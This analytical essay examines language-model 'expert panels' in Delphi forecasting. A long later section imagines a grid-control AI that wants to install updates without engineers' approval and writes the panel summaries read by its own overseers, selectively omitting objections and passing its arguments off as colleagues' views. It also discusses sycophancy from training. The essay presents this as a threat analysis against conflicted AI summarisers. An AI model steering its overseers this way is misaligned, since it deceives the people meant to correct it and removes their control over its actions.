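Lorenz and Fritz's most impressive result is a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 between the panel's estimates and the true values, for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 on three security benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that estimates and true values lie on a straight line. The benchmarks measure how often various AI agents succeed at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers hid one success rate, showed the panel the others along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing number. Five personas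 each answered once, and the panel's estimate was the mean of their answers. There was no mediator and no second round, so the result applies only to averaging the answers to five prompts.

The estimates missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents. Memory doesn't explain this accuracy, because when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to state the scores on one benchmark, Cybench, without seeing any other results, the errors were about three to four times as large.

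Two details make the correlations weaker evidence of expert judgment. On BountyBench, agents fixed between 25% and 90% of the flaws they were given but detected at most 12.5% of them, so predicting lower scores for detection than for repair is enough to produce a high correlation. Within a single type of task, the average correlation was 0.71. Most of the panel's skill also depended on the agents' names. With the names and the benchmark hidden, the correlation fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two benchmarks. The names let the models rank the AI systems roughly by strength and place the missing one between its neighbours. A panel estimating how many criminal groups will take up ransomware has no neighbouring answers to use.

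The panelists' uncertainty estimates were also poor. Each panelist gave a plausible range, and the true value fell inside it in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

### Comparisons with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz did use a mediator and two rounds when they reran three human studies. In the first, by Murray and colleagues, two panels of security experts had estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from increasingly capable AI systems. GPT-5.1's panel differed from human panel A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human panels were 16.6 points apart.

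GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to one expert panel than the human panels were to each other. By the same arithmetic, it was at least 11.6 points from panel B. Nobody knows which human panel was right, and if Murray and colleagues had recruited only panel B, the same simulated answers would have looked like a failure.

In the ransomware study, both simulated panels tracked the human medians well on probabilities but not on open-ended counts. For the number of criminal groups active when the AI was most capable, against a baseline of 10, the human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. In the sea-level study, both models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure of 120. The sea-level study was published before the models' training ended, so it may have been in their training data, but their estimates still differed from its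 results.

None of these comparisons can show whether the second round improved the answers, because the true values of the quantities are unknown. To test that, researchers need questions whose answers have since become known.

### Does deliberation help?

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested groups of three models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models in each group forecast each question, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of these models.

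They scored the groups by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better. When three different models had the same background information, the second round cut the loss from 0.501 to 0.481, which is like raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. This improvement was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.017), but it was one of four tests and would narrowly miss the stricter threshold usually used in that case. When the three models each had different information, the gain was about the same size but less certain. Groups of three copies of the same model did not improve and may have become slightly worse.

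Schneider and Schramm had expected separate information to help more, because the models could pool it. But the information they supplied didn't improve even the first forecasts, so there was little worth pooling. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more fairly, using up to 30 documents for each of 375 questions from the betting site Polymarket. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all received the more relevant half of the documents, and the system divided the other half among them. After a first forecast, each copy saw the others' probabilities and excerpts from their reasons.

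The table shows their results as Brier scores, which are the average squared differences between the forecast probability and the outcome. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

| Setup | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Half the evidence divided, two rounds, reasons exchanged | 0.178 |
| Same, but every panelist sees all the evidence | 0.193 |
| Same as the first, with a third round | 0.196 |
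| Same as the first, but only one round | 0.206 |
| Same as the first, but numbers exchanged without reasons | 0.211 |

The last two rows fit what Rowe and Wright found with people. Exchanging numbers alone did no better than exchanging nothing, but exchanging reasons helped. The third round lost more than half of the second round's gain. Li and colleagues attribute this to panelists drifting toward a consensus after the useful evidence had spread.

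The claim in the title depends on the gap between the first two rows, which is fragile. When Li and colleagues ran the full system three times on the same model, it averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The score of 0.178 was therefore a good run, and an ordinary run could easily score 0.193. The benefit of exchanging reasons seems better supported, because a second round helped all three models they tried, although it helped the weakest very little.

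Schneider and Schramm's models read one another's reasons in full, and Li and colleagues' models read excerpts. Neither experiment tested the kind of round summary a mediator writes, so the best evidence that simulated panelists learn from one another comes from panels in which no summary writer chose how to present the group's views.

### Agreement among copies

Simulated panels reached consensus more often than human specialists in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026), which repeated an earlier Delphi panel. In that panel, 24 specialists had rated 180 predictions about AI in pathology on seven-point scales. Consensus meant that the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point, and the specialists reached it on 141 predictions (78.3%). The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, models from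 2024 or earlier, at three settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. All nine combinations of model and temperature reached consensus more often than the specialists had, on 83.3% to 100% of the questions.

Each of these "panels" was one model answering the same prompt five times, with no personas, feedback or second round. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so consensus among its answers is almost automatic. Llama 3 at that setting reached consensus on all 180 questions. GPT-3.5 reached consensus on 150 (83.3%), which was every question where the spread of its ratings could be calculated. It gave no usable rating on the other 30.

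The models reached consensus on 33 to 39 of the 39 questions that the specialists had failed to agree on. Llama 3 at temperature 0 was the most unanimous panel and also the furthest from the specialists, differing significantly from them on 46.1% of the questions.

Pantanowitz and colleagues report that higher temperatures brought the models closer to the specialists, and suggest that greater creativity helped the models approximate human judgment. The closer match could also be a statistical effect, because five scattered answers are harder to tell apart from the specialists' ratings than five identical ones. The number of significant differences would therefore fall even if the models had learned nothing about pathology. The researchers do acknowledge that higher agreement among a model's answers is not "evidence of greater epistemic validity" and reflects the model's consistency.

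Personas seem to add only modest variety. In the malware study, when Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five simulated security professionals with five identical "superforecasters", the panel's estimates moved by 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. In the ransomware study, they compared the effect of changing the persona with that of changing the model.

| Average difference per item | Round 1 | After mediation |
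|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

The second row barely changed because the GPT-5.1 panel and the Opus panel ran separately, and neither saw the other's summary. Each panel's members converged on their own model's answer. Somebody who commissioned only one of these panels would see five experts who started 2.4 points apart and ended half a point apart, and might take that for growing certainty. The other panel would have given the same impression but settled on a different answer.

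Reading the reasons might not reveal the problem either. When the two panels estimated the number of criminal groups, their medians differed by a factor of 6.5 (27 and 175), but every second-round rationale in both panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a crowded market. Lorenz and Fritz sensibly conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

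### How many panelists are really there?

The usual case for a larger panel is that individual errors cancel out, which they do only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose that each panelist's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two panelists have correlation ρ. The average of n answers then has an error variance of

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent panelists, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. The effective panel size is the number of independent panelists whose average would be equally reliable:

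n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Assumed ρ | 5 panelists count as | 50 panelists count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between panelists (ρ) is 0.6, adding 45 simulated panelists to a panel of five is equivalent to adding about a sixth of one independent expert. No panel, however large, could be equivalent to more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent experts.

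The value 0.6 is an assumption, and nobody has measured ρ for a Delphi panel of personas. Li and colleagues cite research in which models from different providers made correlated errors at rates above 60%, but that rate is not the same quantity as ρ. For personas on a single model, ρ could be higher than 0.6. Human experts also share textbooks, conferences and mistakes, so 50 of them also provide fewer than 50 independent opinions. But a facilitator can look for experts who trained in different places, whereas personas on one model all share the same training.

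The formula also shows what Li and colleagues were trying to achieve. In their simplified model, three panelists who read the same evidence have perfectly correlated errors and count as one independent panelist. If half of each panelist's evidence is private and as informative as the shared half, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the three count as 1.5. This assumes that the private documents have nothing in common, which is unlikely when they all concern the same question.

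### Simulated panels that judge AI

Some of the first uses of these panels have been to judge how dangerous AI systems are. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied one to safety cases, which are a developer's structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Each argument depends on many smaller claims, such as that the developer would take the system offline within a day if it proved dangerous. The researchers wanted to assign probabilities to the doubts that could undermine those claims.

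Their panel had 50 simulated experts, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, spread over 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panelists answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. Between rounds they saw the statistics and the individual answers. The final average gave more weight to panelists whose estimates had changed little from round to round. The researchers treat steadiness as a sign of credibility, but the rule also favors panelists that ignored the others over those that learned from them.

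They first tried the method on 100 settled Metaculus questions, where it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. This means, for example, that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. The human forecasters had an advantage, since they made some of their forecasts more than six months after the model's training data ended. But calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

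The panel then estimated how likely eight doubts about a safety case on cyberattack risk were to be correct. Seven received between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the doubt that developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting a system down. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the training meant to bring out its dangerous abilities, received 19%. That may be a fair estimate for the systems of early 2025, but it is a language model's estimate of how likely language models are to deceive their developers. Asking 50 copies of the same model doesn't provide an independent check.

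Over ten repeated runs, each estimate varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe this as consistent, but by their own calculation it is far too much variation for a safety case. They worked through a fragment of a safety case with seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). That leaves room for 0.7 points of doubt per component, and the panel's estimates vary by several times as much between identical runs. The researchers also doubt that anyone could reach such confidence in claims about uncertain future events.

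Cyber-risk models use simulated panels more cautiously. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure in which human experts estimate how much AI helps attackers, discuss their estimates and then revise them. A separate simulated Delphi panel answers alongside them, so researchers can compare the two.

Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware model that Lorenz and Fritz later reran. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, which the researchers note could reflect real agreement or a lack of diversity among the personas.

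The comparison also showed that the simulated experts' estimates sometimes implied that a more capable AI system was less dangerous, a fault that averages hide. Risk should rise as the tasks a system can perform get harder, and in the human experts' estimates it did. A regulator who used the simulated estimates to decide which systems need safeguards could exempt the wrong one. The researchers could see the fault because they also had a human panel, but simulated panels are meant to save the expense of convening one.

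### Mixed panels

Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest having human experts refine the model's predictions and reasons with recent information and knowledge of their field. The researchers expect this to reduce groupthink and speed up convergence. It could plausibly reduce groupthink if the model's reasons include points that the experts had missed, but faster convergence is a doubtful benefit because panels readily converge on whatever number they are shown.

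Including the simulated answers in that number can change how the human panelists answer in the next round. The lorry panel's seven members gave a median of 2036. If the facilitator adds four simulated panelists who answer 2042, 2043, 2043 and 2044, the median of all eleven answers is 2042. The facilitator can report that figure truthfully, but the seven people will then believe that the group expects the change six years later than their own median. If each of them moves 30% of the way toward the reported figure, the rate used in the earlier examples, the median of the human answers rises by almost two years.

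A facilitator who adds simulated panelists doesn't have to invent a figure, as someone did in the experiments with false medians, and only has to decide how many to add and what their prompts should contain. Four personas who manage depots and have waited years for a grid connection would probably give later dates than four who sell batteries. Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that ordinary differences of profession change the estimates only slightly, but they didn't write their personas to lean one way. The choice of model may matter more. On the number of criminal groups, adding simulated panelists running on GPT-5.1 would have left a human panel's median about where it was, while adding panelists running on Opus 4.1 would have raised it.

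A facilitator can also run a simulated panel several times in minutes and show people only the most convenient run. The answers shown would still be ones the simulated panelists really gave. Selecting a run this way would be much harder with human experts, who would notice if someone asked them to start again.

Simulated panelists could also substitute for members of a human panel. Pantanowitz and colleagues report that Mueller and colleagues tried to imitate individual experts with AI, in case some could not attend later rounds. The imitations failed, but Mueller and colleagues did find AI useful as an additional source of expertise. Even a better imitation would be awkward in a Delphi panel, because if people with minority opinions are the most likely to leave, the facilitator would be writing the prompts that represent them.

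Proposals for mixed panels cover accuracy and speed more than what participants should be told. Barrett, Fox and colleagues outline a panel in which people read the model's predictions and reasons, but they don't specify whether those predictions would also count toward the group's result. In the pathology study, the disclosure went to the models, whose prompt stated that both humans and AI models would rate the statements, even though the specialists had finished their work before the models began.

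Telling people that some panelists are simulated is necessary, but it doesn't let them correct for the simulated answers. A member of the lorry panel who learns that four of the eleven answers came from a model still sees only the median, 2042. She would need to see the two groups' answers separately to work out that the other people's answers centre on 2036.

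## How the panel can carry the persuasion it was meant to contain

The model that wrote the summary in the ransom item had no stake in the size of the ransom, but other summary writers could have a stake in the panel's answer. Suppose an AI system maintains the control software of a regional power grid, and engineers approve each update before the system installs it. The system proposes to install updates without waiting for approval. It understands the software better than anyone who has to judge the proposal.

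The company that runs the grid asks nine human overseers how likely the change is to make the power supply more reliable. It will go ahead if their median answer is at least 50%. A capable AI might persuade people in conversation, so the overseers do not discuss the proposal with it. They read its written case and then answer anonymously in a three-round Delphi panel. To save time, the company has a copy of the same AI write the summaries between rounds.

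### How the influence passes

The panel prevents the AI from responding to each overseer's doubts in a private chat, and it has every overseer give a first answer before reading any summary. But only the AI, as summary writer, reads all nine rationales. An advocate in a meeting hears only the objections that people choose to voice, and everyone else hears them too. On the panel, the AI alone learns which objections are common, which overseers are close to 50%, and what might change their minds.

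The AI then chooses which reasons to send back, and the overseers receive them as their colleagues' views. The mediator in Lorenz and Fritz's panel returns the main arguments for higher and lower values without attributing them to particular experts, as Delphi's anonymity requires. But an overseer may have taken her reason from the AI's own written case. If the summary presents it as one overseer's view, the other eight will probably mistake the AI's argument for the judgment of a colleague who has weighed the proposal.

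In round 2 the overseers write new rationales, partly about the reasons they have just read. The AI can see which of those reasons persuaded them and use that to choose reasons for the next summary. An overseer who has dropped an objection may not repeat it, so even a complete and honest summary of round 2 may leave it out.

### Four reasons for and five against

Suppose each overseer gives one reason in round 1. Four reasons favour the proposal, such as the days that urgent security fixes now wait for approval. Five count against it, such as the difficulty of undoing a bad update that has reached every substation. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the reasons are independent and equally strong, so that each one doubles the odds in its direction. A reader who starts at even odds and learns f reasons for the proposal and a reasons against it should then give it the probability

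p = 2ᶠ / (2ᶠ + 2ᵃ)

| Reasons in the summary | Odds for a reader with no reason of their own | That reader's probability | Median of the nine overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 16 to 32 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two for, two against | 4 to 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The four for | 16 to 1 | 16/17 | 8/9 |

The last column differs because each overseer already knows one reason and doesn't count it again if the summary repeats it. After round 1, four overseers are at 2/3 and five are at 1/3. The median is 1/3, so the company would reject the proposal.

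Every sentence in all three summaries could be true. The summary with two reasons from each side looks the most even-handed, and it is enough to get the proposal approved. The summary with only the four favourable reasons raises the median to 8/9. It also narrows the range of answers from between 1/3 and 2/3 to between 8/9 and 16/17, so a facilitator who stops when answers converge would stop here. The two-and-two summary leaves the range as wide as it was.

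Real reasons are seldom independent, which can make leaving one out worse. One overseer might write that no update caused a power cut last year, and another that engineers stopped two faulty updates before installation. Someone who reads only the first reason will take it as a sign that the engineers aren't needed.

### Readers who suspect selection

The figure of 16/17 assumes that the reader takes the four favourable reasons as representative of what the panel wrote. A more suspicious reader might know that there were nine equally strong reasons and that the AI returned only the favourable ones. That reader can infer that the other five were unfavourable and return to 1/3. An honest report of the round 1 median would also give readers cause for suspicion, since a median of 1/3 is hard to reconcile with a summary that contains only favourable reasons.

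Often the reader can't tell whether anything is missing. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the panel produced only these four reasons and that the summary left out five others. Her probability is then the average of 16/17 and 1/3, or about 64%, which is still enough for approval. To get below 50%, she would have to be at least 73% sure that the five missing reasons exist. A reader that suspicious would also hold back when the summary writer was honest and the panel really had found nothing against a proposal.

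Whoever chooses the evidence can benefit even when the reader knows exactly how it was chosen. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can't lie about what an investigation finds but can decide how to investigate. For 100 defendants, the prosecutor could choose an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then knows that an incriminated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 people, though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

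The same reasoning applies to the grid. If a third of the AI's proposals would improve the power supply, the AI could send favourable summaries for all of those and for an equal number of bad ones. Perfectly rational overseers who knew this rule would still approve two-thirds of its proposals. Like the prosecutor's investigation, the two-and-two summary is designed to reach the threshold and go no higher.

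Unlike the AI, Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor commits to a method in advance and the judge knows what it is, so the judge's beliefs have to be right on average. The AI chooses what to report after reading the forms, and the overseers don't know how it chooses. A wary overseer can discount every favourable summary, but the AI could get a trusting overseer, who has less protection than the judge, to approve almost any proposal that attracts a few good reasons.

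Experiments suggest that many people are trusting in this sense. Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied how people form beliefs when they see only a selected part of the information. Some participants corrected fully for the selection, but many stated exactly the beliefs they would have held if they had ignored everything they had not seen. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong neglect of selection in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes, and it was more severe when those other people were more sophisticated. These were laboratory tasks about quantities and investments, and overseers who know that the advocate is writing their summaries have more reason to be suspicious than most of these participants did.

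### How persuasive the AI might be

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and people argued for policy positions in one-to-one text chats. The people they tried to persuade rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics, and had spent about eight hours preparing. In a separate experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

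Much of this advantage would not carry over to a Delphi summary. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A round summary is a single text written for nine readers, with no chance to respond to any of them, so it lacks the advantage that these experiments measured best.

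The effects also faded, with AI's dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for the grid, because the overseers vote soon after reading each summary and the company acts on the result.

Short one-way texts can still influence people's views. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested this by showing 2,004 participants mock search pages on four disputed topics. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy support closer to its stance than those who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement made no difference to policy support. A round summary has no search results beside it, so the overseers would have even less to compare it with.

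Panelists might discount an argument if they knew it came from the party that wants approval. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) measured an effect of this kind. The study had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and varied only what they learned about the chatbot beforehand.

| What people learned beforehand | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
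|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| That, and the chatbot's instructions, including its aim to persuade and to hide that aim | 6.3 |

Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to one. Knowing the chatbot's purpose halved its persuasive effect. The overseers know the AI's purpose when they read its written case, but they lose that cue when the same argument comes back as a colleague's reason.

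It is less clear whether they would also trust a reason more because it seemed to come from a person. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages moved people's views of policies by 9.74 points on average. Labeling the author as an AI or a human had no significant effect on persuasion, although nearly everyone believed the labels. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a controlled experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as an AI's, especially compared with arguments labeled as a human expert's. The overseers would take their colleagues to be experts. None of these experiments presented an AI's argument as a fellow panelist's, so the size of the advantage it would gain is unknown.

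### Error, instructions and training

The AI in the example is trying to get its proposal passed, but a summary can steer a panel without that motive. The same one-sided summary could result from error, from the operator's instructions, or from goals the model acquired in training, and the evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

The best evidence for steering by error comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In its second study, 225 groups of three divided real money among charities. In each round, members each proposed a split, discussed the decision by text for five minutes and then each gave a final split. Some discussions had no facilitator. In others, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash either summarised what people had written or followed a set of principles, such as asking for reasons when a group agreed too quickly.

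Neither facilitator produced significantly more agreement than groups reached alone. But the average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the principled one. Nobody had told the model to favour or disfavour any charity. Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the facilitators often repeated a proposal that was far from the others and so gave it more weight. This may be right, but it doesn't explain why the facilitator that mainly summarised had the smaller effect.

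This analysis was exploratory, since the researchers had designed the study to measure agreement. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because there were only 18 comparisons (nine charities for each of two facilitators) and results this strong (p < 0.001) would rarely occur by luck among so few. The experiment also comes closest to testing steering as defined here, because the facilitator's messages moved participants even though they had read everything their group wrote. Panelists who see only the summary might move further.

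Other errors could make a panel look more evenly divided than it is. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led people to see polarised discussion threads as balanced. In the same work, people conformed more to the majority when they saw what percentage of commenters agreed, much as Delphi panelists do when they see a median.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of an operator's instructions, though not in group decisions. In the experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choice would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

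| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbot's text about the sponsored books had a large effect, while listing them first had no clear effect beyond what the search engine achieved. This suggests that the wording of a reason may matter more to a Delphi panel than its place on the page, although an overseer's view of a power grid is presumably firmer than a shopper's preference among unfamiliar books. Hiding the promotion roughly halved the chatbot's lead over the search engine, from 38.8 percentage points to 18.3. An operator of the overseers'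 panel would not need such blunt instructions, because it could ask for a summary that "helps the panel reach a decision" and leave the model to infer which decision the company wants.

Instructing a moderator to seek agreement also affects simulated participants. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports debates between two models with contrarian personas. The models struggled to converge under a neutral moderator. When the moderator was told to build consensus, their final positions shifted markedly toward agreement, while measures of their confidence and cognitive effort stayed the same.

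An operator can also give overseers a writing assistant that influences their rationales before the AI summarises them. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant built on GPT-3 that the researchers had configured to favour one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

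One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people with such an assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and start evaluating the ones on the screen. In a Delphi panel, the idea an overseer would have remembered may be the one the others lack. Even an assistant that only polishes the text can systematically change how readers perceive the writer's opinions, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026).

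The third source is training. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to like answers that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of one set of these ratings, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how training can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. A reward model learns to predict what raters prefer, and the harder a developer pushes the language model toward high predicted ratings, the more any preference the raters have for agreement can affect its answers. The same pressure arises without further training if the model drafts many answers and software keeps the one with the highest predicted rating.

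Researchers still dispute how much sycophancy comes from this stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that the mixed findings partly reflect a flaw in measurement. Researchers often count how many answers change after a user disagrees, but this count doesn't distinguish a model that was strongly swayed by the objection from one that only weakly favored its first answer. It is also unclear whether a sycophantic summary writer in the overseers' panel would side with the majority of five, the company that runs it, or the proposal in its prompt.

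Some systems explicitly aim for agreement. Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested one, the Habermas Machine, on divisive political questions. Its reward model predicts how much participants will endorse each draft statement (*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, 2026). The experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents (*The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, 2026). Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided than they began. Because the questions had no agreed answers, the experiments couldn't show whether people had changed their views for good reasons.

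A reward for agreement doesn't always work against dissenters. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revisions it wrote after reading participants' critiques gave minority views too much weight. In the grid panel, the minority is the four overseers who support the proposal, so the same tendency would help the AI even if the AI didn't intend it.

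Researchers can introduce a preference for agreement by how they compare models. In *From Divergence to Consensus*, Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025) had three models propose compromises to pairs of students over 75 sessions. If either student refused, the model tried again, and it could propose a middle position or reword the question. The researchers judged the models by how many attempts they needed and how closely the accepted text resembled the students' first opinions. ChatGPT performed best and never needed more than three rounds of revision. The resemblance score penalises a model for pulling people away from where they started, but a developer who selected models only for needing few attempts would favour those that wear people down. Neither measure tests whether the agreement was correct.

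Parisi and colleagues found a similar problem with asking participants what they like. Participants preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the facilitators did not make contributions more equal. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitator moved the money. Training on such ratings would reward a facilitator for seeming fair.

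This evidence makes it plausible that a model would slant a summary toward agreement or toward whoever it is trying to please. But none of these studies found a model slanting a panel's summaries to win approval for its own proposal, as the AI does in the example, and none tested a round summary in a Delphi panel of human experts. The Habermas Machine comes close to such a test, because people wrote opinions and then read and responded to a text that a model had composed from them. However, that text was a statement for them to endorse, not a report of their reasons.

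### When influence is legitimate

Delphi is meant to pass on good reasons, so a summary isn't objectionable just because it influences the panel. If one overseer knows that the backup control room can't reverse an update, and the summary of that reason leads the other eight to lower their answers, the panel has worked as intended.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, drawing on earlier work about manipulation, argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose. This applies to the chatbot that secretly promotes books, but not to error, which has no purpose to conceal and can mislead an overseer just as badly. The definition of steering covers both, because it compares the overseer's answer with the one she would have given after reading every form.

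However, steering in this sense isn't always bad. Suppose that two of the five objections make the same point in different words. An overseer who reads all nine forms may count that point twice and answer 1/3. If a summary merges the two objections, four reasons remain on each side, and she answers 1/2. The summary has led her to a better answer than the full set of forms would have.

A more useful test is whether she would keep her new answer after reading all nine forms and learning who wrote the summary, what they wanted and why they merged or omitted anything. The merged objection passes because she can see that it was one point. The two-and-two summary fails if the five objections differ, because she would return to 1/3. An argument from the AI itself can also pass if it still convinces her once she knows where it came from.

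Asking people whether they stand by their answer is an imperfect way to apply this. After their experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored and let them choose again between their book and one dollar. In the three groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share who chose the book fell by about five percentage points, and most of those who had originally chosen it did so again. A debriefing can't show whether they liked the book on its merits or the chatbot had shaped the taste by which they judged it.

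A facilitator can also improve a group's answer without knowing the correct one. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member held some information that the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. In two of the three conditions, a language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too fast. With the model, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it.

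Groups also reached unanimity more often with the model's help, so a rise in agreement is not in itself a sign of steering. When the model addressed the whole group, members disclosed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it. Córdova and colleagues had kept the candidates' ratings from the model, and it had no candidate to promote. The AI in the grid panel has a preferred outcome and extensive knowledge of the subject. The experiment therefore supports using models as facilitators, but it gives little support for using one that favors an outcome.

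### Human facilitators and the final vote

Human facilitators can select reasons too, and Sackman made that charge long before language models existed. There is no good evidence that models are more biased at the task than people. Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitator for comparison, and readers preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) did compare a model with human facilitators. Participants valued how the model gathered and organised information but found it more distracting, partly because its messages were much longer. The model mainly affected what information entered the discussion, which is also where a summary writer has power.

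The objection is correct about facilitators who have no stake in the result. But no company would ask a contractor bidding for a job to summarise the panel's doubts about the bid, even though the contractor is human. The same conflict of interest would disqualify the AI in the grid panel. People may overlook the conflict because the copy of the AI that writes the summaries looks like separate software.

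The problem is worse with an AI than with a human facilitator for two further reasons. First, Speed and Metwally argue that a facilitator needs deep and broad expertise. In the grid panel, the AI has more expertise than its overseers, which makes it attractive as a summary writer but also makes its omissions hard for them to spot. Second, human facilitators have different biases, which may partly cancel out over many panels. If one model summarises a hundred panels, all the summaries can have the same slant, and comparing the panels' results would not reveal it.

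The other objection, that the overseers keep the final vote, is true, but a vote only protects people from having a decision imposed on them. They can still decide on the basis of a selected set of reasons. The people in Parisi and colleagues' groups also had the final say, since each entered their own split in private after the discussion, and the Air Force officers who received false statistics chose their own answers. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example convicts 30 innocent people while free to acquit them.

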